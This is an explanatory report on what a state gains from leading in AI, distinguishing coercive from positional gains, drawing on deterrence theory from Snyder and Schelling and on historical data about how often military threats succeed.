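# Coercive and Positional Gains from an AI Lead, and What Defence Can Deny

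## What does an AI lead bring a state, and what does it mean to deny it?

An AI lead is an advantage that one state, or bloc of states, has over its rivals, either in what its AI systems can do or in how widely its economy uses them. The state ahead is the leader and the state behind is the follower. Most writers are thinking of the United States and China. They ask what the leader stands to gain and what the follower can do to limit that gain.

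A country may build the best AI models in the world and do little with them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) identifies five contests where most commentators see one race. States compete to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), to spread AI through their economies, to dominate the world market for AI systems, and to put AI to military and intelligence use. The fifth contest is to avoid a slide in safety standards that ends in a disaster. A state could lead in one contest and trail in another. Jackson also doubts that winning any of them brings the full benefits at once. The benefits build up over years and are reduced by accidents and misuse along the way, so a slower country that manages those problems better could end up ahead.

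Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point about armed forces in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI that draws on interviews with national security leaders. He said that how well a military absorbs the technology is what counts, because the technology is no use to a military that can't absorb it.

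Analysts usually measure a capability lead in time. In hacking, for example, most assessments put China either level with the best models or slightly less than a year behind, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some critics infer from gaps of this size that neither the United States nor China could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a few months might be enough. If AI systems came to do AI research without human help, they argue, the first country to reach that point could scale up its research so fast that its rival never caught up. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat this kind of compounding only as a possibility. Whether small leads grow by themselves is a large open question in the field, and much of the disagreement about what a lead is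 worth depends on the answer.

### What states hope to win

Military superiority is the most discussed gain from an AI lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that states with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) will hold "complete dominance" over states without it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority." *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against racing for superintelligence, quotes both men as examples of the thinking behind the race.

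The military argument rests more on the pace of invention than on any one weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja list missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, then add that the greater advantage would be the ability to develop and field each new breakthrough sooner than anyone else. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century's worth of progress. Such progress could expose missile submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find and which navies plan to keep in service for decades. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, but it explains why strategists worry about the use of AI in research.

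An AI lead can also bring economic growth, which official documents often list first. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. Standards matter because a firm whose products already meet them can sell abroad more easily. There is a historical case for taking the economic gains as seriously as the military ones. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have. Their examples include the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors determine their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it eventually brought European navies to coasts that had been safe from them.

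Scientific discovery is partly a gain in itself and partly a means to the other two. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reproduces a passage from the Action Plan in which President Trump wrote of "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and, in the next sentence, of new industries and the global balance of power.

Accounts of an AI lead rarely list prestige as a separate gain. They bring it in through comparisons, as when the plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with experts' comments, likens the AI race to the space race. The United States got some useful technology from the Moon landings, but most people remember that it got there first.

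### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest gain an AI lead could bring a state is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). The definition concerns what a state could do, so a state might hold such an advantage and never use it. What counts as decisive also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to conquer anything today.

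Later writers have defined the idea more strictly. *Scenarios and branch points* defines it as having an effective answer to every move opponents could make. Patell and Guest define it as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power, and to keep doing so indefinitely.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers discussed whether the United States met this definition in the first years of the atomic bomb. One thought the American monopoly might have met it if the United States had struck Soviet cities with its few bombs and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large stretch of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing some cities might only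 have led Soviet armies to invade the rest of Europe. The question can't be settled, but if even sole possession of the atomic bomb is a doubtful case, ordinary technological leads fall far short of the definition.

Today the chief obstacle to a decisive military advantage is other countries' nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leader might not gain one. Patell and Guest are also doubtful, because the leader would need a long list of technical successes to push the expected harm from retaliation below the level of an unacceptable disaster. But they add that rivals may act on the fear of a decisive strategic advantage whether or not anyone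 can gain one, and might even start a preventive war. The fear is therefore a problem in itself, and strategists have looked for ways to make a bid for dominance less tempting.

### Punishment and denial

Writers on denial have drawn on Cold War deterrence theory, above all the work of the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. In a Princeton research monograph of January 1959, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, Snyder distinguished two ways of deterring an enemy. His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) then set out to join deterrence and defence, which earlier strategic writing had kept apart, in a single theory. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes Snyder's description of deterrence as "the power to dissuade as opposed to the power to coerce or compel." According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy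 during the Cold War*, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces its capabilities. The same army can serve both purposes, discouraging an attack before a war and fighting it off once the war begins.

Deterrence by punishment is a threat to make the attacker suffer even if the attack succeeds. For example, the United States promised to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The strikes would not have kept Soviet tanks out of West Germany, but the threat of them was meant to convince Moscow that the harm from invading would outweigh the gain.

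Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. A force meant for denial has to be able to do the fighting itself. In Europe, that meant having enough troops and weapons near the border to stop an invasion there. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) distinguishes such forces from a "tripwire," a small garrison whose job is to be attacked and so set off retaliation from elsewhere.

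A simple model, which Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George, helps to show why the two behave differently. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the chance that the defender responds, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is 10 and the attacker's total loss from a nuclear reply is 100. If the attacker puts the chance of a reply at one in ten, the left side is 10 and the right side is 9, so the threat is just enough to deter the attack. If the chance falls to one in twenty, the sides are 5 and 9.5, and the threat fails. Western Europeans had a similar worry once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. American retaliation would have been as terrible as ever, but they had begun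 to doubt that a president would order it.

Denial, by contrast, can deter with the threat of modest losses because the response is almost certain, since an invader triggers it simply by arriving. Suppose the defender's forces would inflict a loss of only 2, and the attacker is 90% sure of meeting them. The left side is then 1.8 and the right side is 1, so the attacker does not invade. Yamashita adds that the losses from denial are easier to estimate in advance.

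The model is crude because it treats a response as wiping out the attacker's gain. That fits denial well but punishment badly, since a state that is bombed may still keep the land it took. Snyder accepted that nobody can draw a perfectly sharp line between denial and punishment. An army that halts an invasion, for example, also kills many invaders.

Strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. But denial may be too weak to deter anyone unless it nearly guarantees that an attack will fail.

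### Three policies under one name

Writers on AI have borrowed Snyder's word and spread it over policies that have little in common.

The first is sabotage. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, states would disable any rival project that threatened to bring AI dominance. The MIRI essay classes the core of this as denial, which fits Snyder's logic, because if the unwanted act is building the AI, wrecking the data centre makes the act fail. But the saboteur need not wait for an attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call it preemption.

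Others use "denial" to mean withholding what a rival needs to build AI. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a digital immune system*, calls denial the centrepiece of American AI policy under two successive administrations. At the time, Washington barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, restricted the machines that make such chips, and required American cloud companies to flag foreign customers who trained large models on their servers. Nouri thinks the policy has limits. Huawei had linked large numbers of its own chips into a system that ran a big Chinese model better than Nvidia's H800 did, though chip for chip it still trailed Nvidia's best. This policy is better called input denial. It slows a rival but does not protect the country that adopts it from attack. It is also mostly useful to the leader, because the leader has something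 to withhold.

The remaining sense of denial, defensive denial, is the closest to Snyder's border troops. A state leaves its rival's AI alone and makes itself hard to hurt or coerce, so that the rival gains less from a bid for dominance. Nouri's main proposal is of this kind. A model that has learned the normal readings of a power grid could flag an intrusion before the equipment breaks, and another could check orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens and stop production when it found a match. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes broader defences. Its alternative to threats of sabotage centres on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack, keep working and recover. The measures include dispersing and hardening AI facilities, much stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and practice at running essential services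 when some systems are down. Mazarr would also keep the means to retaliate, so the proposal includes some deterrence by punishment.

The rest of this report focuses on defensive denial. A follower can pursue it without bombing anyone's data centre, and a leader has less reason to fear a follower who chooses this approach. It is less clear what defensive denial would achieve, even if it worked completely.

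If a country's defences against hacking, engineered disease and coercion never failed, the benefit of attacking it (B in George's model) would fall to zero. But B leaves out what the leader can gain without breaching anyone's defences. The leader's economy may grow faster than the defended country's every year, perhaps until it has what RAND researchers call a decisive economic advantage, where the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer close it. Its scientists may find new drugs and materials first. Other governments may adopt its standards, buy its systems and send their brightest students to its universities. Mazarr seems to recognise this problem, since the same essay lists continued investment in AI, to avoid "falling decisively behind," as a separate part of the strategy. A government deciding whether to join the race therefore has to consider both the risk of attack and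 the possibility that even a perfectly defended country could end up poor, backward and ignored beside the leader.

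## What separates a coercive gain from a positional one?

The risk of attack and the risk of being left behind correspond to two kinds of gain for the leader. A coercive gain is one the leader can get only by threatening or harming its rival. A positional gain is a relative gain in wealth, knowledge or status that the leader gets regardless of the rival's defences. The idea of coercive gains comes from Cold War strategic theory, while the idea of positional gains draws on an economist's book about the limits of growth and a long debate over whether states care more about how much they gain or about who gains more.

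### Taking and hurting

In the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways a state can use force. It can take what it wants, which Schelling called brute force. An army can occupy a province, for example, without the enemy's agreement. A state can also use force to hurt. Inflicting pain gains nothing directly, so unless the aim is revenge or sport, its only purpose is to change someone's behaviour. This works only if the victim expects more pain and believes that complying will prevent it, because someone who faces certain death either way has no reason to comply.

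Military strength can protect a country from conquest without protecting it from harm. As Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." If two equal armies meet at a border, neither takes the other's land. But two countries with nuclear missiles can each destroy the other's cities, because neither side's missiles can stop the other's. In the 1960s, people believed the Soviet Union could destroy Chicago but not capture it. Fear of retaliation may still keep a country from firing, and Schelling recognised that a state's willingness to hurt depends on what it would suffer in return.

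A follower with a strong army may stop an invasion, but that army can't protect a power grid that the leader's hackers can shut down from abroad. To deny the leader the power to hurt it, the follower has to protect whatever it would suffer from losing. Schelling observed that in most earlier wars an army had to beat the opposing army before it could reach the people behind it, and that nuclear missiles removed this step. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases would remove it too.

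Schelling uses "coercion" only for the power to hurt. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide for military officers, explains that coercion leaves the decision with the victim, who may refuse, while brute force makes the victim's decision irrelevant. Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, Schelling's word for using a threat to make someone act or stop acting.

The term "coercive gain" covers brute force as well as threats, because both depend on the rival being open to harm. A leader might seize an island, or get it by threatening to black out the rival's cities. A rival with good enough defences would keep the island in either case.

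Brute force and coercion also overlap in practice. American troops captured Mexico City in 1847, and according to Schelling, the United States then traded the capital for everything it wanted from the war. Schelling thought the difference lay as often in the intention as in the instrument. One of his examples is prison, which succeeds by holding many criminals if the aim is to keep them off the streets, but by holding few if the aim is to deter crime.

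Coercion doesn't require weapons. Biddle recalls that in 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt the military operations they had begun after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. The Trump administration later threatened Mexico with economic sanctions to make it do more to discourage migration. Biddle adds that military power is always in the background of American threats, but Britain was an ally and had little reason to fear American bombs. A country that wants to be safe from coercion therefore has to consider its dependence on foreign lenders and suppliers as well as the defence of its borders.

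### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. He never defined the term neatly, and scholars have since used it in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concluded that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed, or nearly so, unless quality is sacrificed, at least in the short or medium term. Economic growth can bring everyone more food and clothing, but not a house in the best street. If all the bidders become twice as rich, the price rises and the same people get the houses, because the outcome depends on how the bidders rank in wealth.

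Later writers moved the idea towards comparison. For the economist Robert Frank, a positional good is one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, such as a smart suit. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term for goods whose value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. Their main example is education, since a degree is less help in getting a job when other applicants have better degrees. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's version explains more, since rank in education matters because good jobs are few.

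Some of what an AI leader can win fits Hirsch's description. Only one country can be the first to do something, and a brilliant researcher who moves to the leader's universities no longer teaches the follower's students. Wealth as a whole does not fit, because Hirsch put ordinary output in a separate "material economy" that can keep growing for everyone. But a country's rank in wealth helps determine whether it gets the scarce things, so a leader that grows faster will tend to get more of them.

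A positional gain must be relative, and it must also not depend on the rival's weakness. Weapons show why the first condition isn't enough. A fighter plane is worth much more if the enemy's planes are worse than if they are better, which makes it a positional good by Brighouse and Swift's definition, but its owner gains from it only through force or threat.

### Who gains more

Scholars of international relations distinguish an absolute gain, which is how much better off a state is than before, from a relative gain, which is how much it has gained compared with another state. Suppose the leader's economy grows from 100 to 300 while the follower's grows from 100 to 150. The follower is 50% richer, but its share of the combined total has fallen from a half to a third. The leader has made a large positional gain without making the follower any poorer. Some of the follower's growth may even come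 from the leader's medicines and software.

Why would the follower mind? Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, gave the answer of the realist school, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. A partner that gains more from a deal today may use the difference to attack tomorrow. Grieco put the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what an outcome is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. In the example above, the follower's V is 50 and the leader's W is 200, so the gap is 150. If k is 0.1, the outcome is worth 35 to the follower, and the follower will be content with it. If k is 0.5, the outcome is worth −25, and the follower would rather neither economy had grown. Grieco expected states to mind the gap less with an ally than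 with an adversary.

On this account, states worry about the gap mainly because the leader might one day turn it into military power. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, likewise traced the concern to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. If nothing could hurt the follower, it would have no security reason to worry about the leader's growth. It would still have Hirsch's reason, because a perfectly safe country can want things that only rank brings and can dislike coming second.

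Scholars disagree about how much relative gains motivate states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed with a formal model that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Roughly, this is because a country that refuses a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the other countries that accept theirs. Snidal also found that even between two states, the effect is much smaller unless they already face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

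Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. In the exchange that followed, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal offered a further proof that did not rely on those assumptions. Relative gains should matter a good deal when only the United States and China are involved. The Indonesian or Brazilian government, choosing between American and Chinese AI systems, has more reason to consider only how much it would gain itself.

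Some political scientists think the debate over absolute and relative gains is misconceived. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay written for students, follows R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that anything worth fighting over is something to divide, so more for one side always means less for the other. When India and China reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The argument seems right about territory but is less convincing about economic growth, since a drug discovered in Boston doesn't leave Shanghai with less.

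Positional gains can still leave a rival poorer in absolute terms. If the leader's factories bid up the price of a scarce metal, the follower pays more for it or goes without. Hirsch also thought that competition for positional goods tends to be wasteful, because everyone works harder for the same few prizes. Much the same is true when two countries each spend heavily to be first, since only one can be.

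### The invulnerable rival

Suppose the leader in AI could not hurt its rival. Its attacks would fail, and the rival's government would have no reason to give in to its threats. Any gain the leader would still get from being ahead is positional, and any gain it would lose is coercive.

The leader can no longer dictate the rival's foreign policy or seize territory, but it keeps its faster growth and the prestige of being first.

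The same reasoning fits in one line:

value = (1 − d)C + S

C is the coercive gain the leader would make against a rival with no defences, d is the share of C that the rival's defences remove, and S is the positional gain. The lead is worth C + S if the defences achieve nothing (d = 0), and only S, the residual payoff, if they work perfectly (d = 1).

The formula is only an illustration, because there is no common unit for coercive gains such as a province and positional gains such as a Nobel Prize. The terms may also affect one another. A follower that spends heavily on bunkers and spare power stations has less to invest in its own growth, so a rise in d could raise S. A leader that grows rich enough might also be able to afford the means to overcome those defences, so S in one decade could add to C in the next. A government would need at least rough estimates of all three terms before it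 could use the formula to decide whether racing was worthwhile.

The test also depends on what it means to hurt a rival. A workable definition is that the leader hurts a rival by making it worse off than if the leader had left it alone, except by winning a prize that both were free to compete for. Bombing a rival's laboratory therefore counts as hurting it, but beating it to a discovery doesn't. It isn't always obvious, though, what leaving a country alone would involve or which prizes are open to all.

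### Hard cases

Gains in foreign markets are fairly easy to classify. Suppose the leader's AI companies win customers in Brazil and Indonesia away from the follower's companies. The follower's exporters lose money, but no firewall or missile defence would have kept those customers. The leader would have won them from an invulnerable rival too, so the gain is positional.

The size of a positional gain depends partly on competition among the leader's own firms. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on growth after AI can do most human work, describes a scenario in which American AI systems instruct workers in German factories. If only one American company offered this service, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the benefit. If several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of it.

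The distinction is less clear if the leader coerces the buyer, for example by threatening Brazil with tariffs unless it drops the follower's systems. Under the test, the leader makes a coercive gain against Brazil and a positional gain against the follower. The follower could prevent this only by protecting Brazil as well as itself, which is a much larger task.

Technical standards can bring both kinds of gain at once. If engineers everywhere build to the leader's rules for how AI agents identify themselves and pay one another, the leader's companies will make the early sales, which are a positional gain. The influence that comes with writing the standard is a positional good in Hirsch's sense, because a market often has room for only one standard. The follower may benefit too, because its products will also work abroad. But if the standard relies on digital certificates that the leader can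 revoke, and foreign systems stop working without them, anything the leader could extract by threatening to revoke them would be a coercive gain.

Claiming resources that nobody owns seems positional unless the leader uses force to keep a rival out. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with a temporary lead could claim much of the rest and so make its lead permanent. It would take nothing from the rival, and the rival's defences at home would make no difference. But if the rival then sent up its own spacecraft and the leader shot them down, the leader would be using brute force, and the rival could reduce the leader's gain by protecting its spacecraft better.

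Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output would end up with about 60% of the solar system's resources or more than 90%. To the extent that reaching the higher figure requires keeping latecomers out by force, the gain is coercive. Even a peaceful claim is hard to classify under the test, because the rival loses nothing it owned but could reasonably complain of harm if it were permanently shut out from nearly all the solar system's energy.

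How a theft is classified depends on who is stealing. If the leader breaks into the follower's laboratories and copies a chip design, the theft is a coercive gain, because the leader would have got nothing from a follower whose networks it couldn't enter. It is a form of brute force, even though the leader has threatened nobody and the follower still has the design. Any money the leader makes from the design is also a coercive gain, because it depended on the break-in.

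When the follower steals from the leader, the theft reduces S, and the defences that matter are the leader's. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others. Much of this copying involves no break-in. A foreign company can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own model on the answers of a model it pays to use. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer, and Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The invulnerable-rival test doesn't help us decide where learning from a competitor ends and stealing begins.

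Cutting a country off from AI services is the hardest case to classify. Schelling found a similar ambiguity in naval blockades. It was never quite clear whether the blockades of Germany in the two world wars were meant to make life unendurable for civilians or to weaken the German forces by denying them economic support, and nobody had to choose because either result would help.

A leader that refuses to sell its AI to a follower might likewise have several purposes. It might want to keep the extra productivity for itself. Forethought notes that blocking such sales would lower America's output but raise its share of the world's future output. The gain is positional if the leader makes no demand and the follower was never a customer. But the leader might instead cut off an existing customer at the start of a war to paralyse ministries and hospitals that run on its models, which is brute force.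 Or it might offer to restore the service if the follower changes some policy, which is coercion of the kind Eisenhower used over Suez.

Even when the purpose is clear, whether a gain is coercive or positional depends on what the follower had before. If the leader keeps its models at home, a country that never used them loses nothing it had, but one that has spent five years rebuilding its tax office around them loses a great deal, even though nobody has breached its defences. A cut-off can therefore badly hurt a country that is invulnerable in the sense of having secure borders and networks. It doesn't hurt a country that is invulnerable in the sense that it could switch to other models the next morning, and the leader then keeps only whatever advantage its better models bring.

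The stricter meaning is better because it treats dependence on a rival as a weakness like any other. Few countries would meet it, and the dependence of the rest might give the leader leverage, which is one way a positional lead could become the power to coerce. But a threat to withdraw a service, like any other threat, gets the leader what it wants only if the other side gives in.

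## How often do strong states get what they want by threats?

Since 1918, most governments that received a military threat have refused at least part of what the other side demanded. A state with an AI lead has gained nothing yet if its threat is refused. If refusals are common, its coercive gain could be smaller than its power suggests, even before the follower builds any new defences.

### Counting threats

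*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases of compellence, in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The list excludes warnings against actions not yet taken, such as Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to American troops not to enter North Korea. It also excludes threats between countries already at war, and cases where a state seized land first and then told the owner to drop its claim. It includes bluffs, since a target can't be sure at the time which threats are bluffs.

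The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%. Winning by force doesn't count as success. The threat against Iraq in 1991 failed, for example, because Saddam Hussein rejected it and the United States and its allies had to drive his troops out of Kuwait. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) applied a stricter test to the same data, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force at all. A little over 30% of threats met that standard.

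Deterrence seems to work more often. Sechser cites two studies in which threats meant to protect another country succeeded 50% and 59% of the time. He calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

One might expect stronger challengers to do better. In the raw data they did worse, as these figures from Sechser show:

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
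|---|---|---|
| Outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not outspend the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

These comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases. When Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and each pair's history of conflict, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that nuclear weapons didn't help challengers than that they made their threats less effective. The last two rows suggest that targets paid more attention to whether a challenger meant its threat than to how strong it was, although a state that mobilises its troops probably also cares more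 about winning.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are too destructive to be much use for compellence. Nuclear weapons can't rescue hostages, and using them to seize a city might destroy it. A state that used them to settle an ordinary dispute would face an international outcry, so its target has good reason to doubt the threat. In 1979, for example, Iran did not release the embassy hostages even though the United States had nuclear weapons.

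### When the threat was nuclear

Most threats by nuclear-armed states have not included a nuclear signal. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a 2024 working paper, Downes and Glaser found such signals in only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. They also made their own list of cases since 1945 in which a state combined a demand with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. They found ten, of which three worked.

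Even the three successes are open to argument. Japan surrendered in August 1945 after the United States threatened to keep dropping atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union had just invaded Manchuria, and historians still dispute which mattered more. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1969, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China then agreed to negotiate over the border but conceded nothing in the talks.

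With only ten cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat against Britain and France over Suez in 1956 as a success. They count the threat that brought China to negotiate as a failure, because some fighting came first. Downes and Glaser judge both cases the other way, and credit the British and French withdrawal from Suez to American economic pressure.

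*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) also reports success rates of about a third or less. American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the estimate, and threats by stronger states in general have succeeded 36% of the time. But the 36% is Sechser's own figure for challengers that outspent their targets, so it doesn't independently confirm his result. The American figures come from separate studies, the oldest from 1978.

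### Why targets refuse

A target has reason to give in only if complying would cost it less than defying. Suppose it expects punishment with probability p if it defies the challenger, and with probability q even if it complies. H is the harm the punishment would do, A is the value to the target of what the challenger is asking for, and L is what the target would lose by looking weak. It should then comply if

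(p − q)H > A + L

A stronger challenger can do more harm and may be more willing to do it, so H and p tend to rise with its strength. Scholars who study failed threats have argued that the other terms can rise too.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, concentrates on L. A state that gives way once may invite further demands, so even a small concession can lead to larger losses. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation, and so to offer too little. His example is the 1939 crisis, when Finland refused to give territory to the much stronger Soviet Union and fought a war instead. This one case shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how many failed threats it explains.

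A strong state may also be tempted to ask for too much, which raises A. A ruler has little reason to accept a demand that he give up power, since the punishment for refusing may be no worse. In 1989 the United States demanded the removal of Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, and had to invade to get it. A rival government might likewise refuse to abandon its AI programme if it thought the programme essential to its survival.

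Pauly concentrates on q. The steps a challenger takes to make its threat believable can also make the target doubt that complying will spare it, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 100, p is 0.9, A is 20 and L is 10. If q is 0.1, the left side is 80 and the right side is 30, so the target complies. If q is 0.7, the left side falls to 20 and the target defies the threat, even though it is as severe and credible as before.

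A target may expect punishment even if it complies, because the challenger has other complaints against it. In the 1980s South Africa's government believed that giving up its nuclear weapons would not ease sanctions, because other countries were also punishing it for apartheid. Iraq admitted weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, but its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. According to Pauly, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that their choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them.

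Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Pauly credits this partly to British and American reassurance. The two governments kept opponents of a deal out of the talks and showed the Libyans how much they already knew, so that confessing would not create new grounds for punishment. Eight years later, British and American air power helped overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Even after that, Iran accepted limits on its own nuclear programme in 2015, though the United States later withdrew from the agreement. Pauly's cases are all disputes over nuclear weapons, where a government has most to fear from disarming, so the fear of punishment after compliance may matter less when the stakes are lower.

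*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, which is why a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. An AI leader might struggle to establish that reputation, especially if its first demand would weaken the follower. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. A follower that surrendered its best chips would likewise be less able to refuse the next demand.

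### Would an AI leader do better?

A state can gain a lot from coercion even if most of its threats fail, because success rates count only the threats that states chose to make. Suppose a powerful state wants something from 100 countries. Seventy give way as soon as they learn what it wants. It threatens the other 30, and ten of them give in. Only a third of its threats succeed, but it gets what it wants from 80 of the 100 countries.

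Weak states also choose their threats selectively. A country that threatens a richer one probably has unusually good reason to expect success, which may help explain the 59.6% in the table. Downes and Glaser argue that governments take known differences in strength into account before a crisis begins. Those that stay in a crisis tend to be well matched in some combination of strength and determination, so strength alone no longer predicts who will back down.

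Sechser counts only explicit demands, so it is hard to tell how many concessions come before any threat. He thinks this omits less than it would in a study of deterrence, since it is difficult to hint at a demand for a specific action. Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have won many silent concessions. A concession large enough to justify a nuclear threat would be easy to notice, and a country that feared such a threat could wait to see whether it came. Sechser and Fuhrmann also modelled jointly whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work, and still found no advantage for nuclear states. These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear weapons bring hidden gains, but weaker reasons to doubt that an AI lead would, because the leader's rivals might make many small concessions on trade or diplomacy that no one could trace to fear.

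The cases also differ from the rivalry that most writers on AI have in mind. In Sechser's data, only 20 of the 242 challenger-target pairs are two major powers, while 206 have a minor power as the target. The nuclear crises are more similar, since several were between the United States and the Soviet Union, or between the Soviet Union and China. Downes and Glaser argue that once both sides can survive an attack and destroy everything the other values, having more weapons brings no real bargaining advantage, and the outcome depends on which side cares more about the dispute. For example, an AI lead that left China's nuclear forces intact would give the United States little more leverage in a dispute over Taiwan if China cared more about the island.

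A threat could work better if the target didn't know about the capability behind it. Japan's leaders had gone to war and kept fighting without knowing that the United States might build an atomic bomb, so they couldn't take it into account. Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to help the challenger when a threat surprises the target in this way. Two of the four nuclear threats they class as surprises worked, compared with one of the other six. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the argument makes sense. If AI research produced a new weapon in secret, the leader's first threat might be more effective than the historical average suggests, but rivals would know what to expect from later ones.

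AI might also make threats easier to believe. A state leading in AI that could switch off one ministry's computers would have a punishment it could use in a minor dispute, which nuclear weapons have never provided. Sechser's figures cover only threats of military force, so they don't show how often threats of cyberattack or economic sanctions succeed. Automation could affect even nuclear threats. National Affairs' *credible threats* summarises survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public, in which automated nuclear threats in an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia could be more credible and increase willingness to back down. Pauly's argument suggests a drawback, since the target would also have to trust that the machine wouldn't fire if the target complied.

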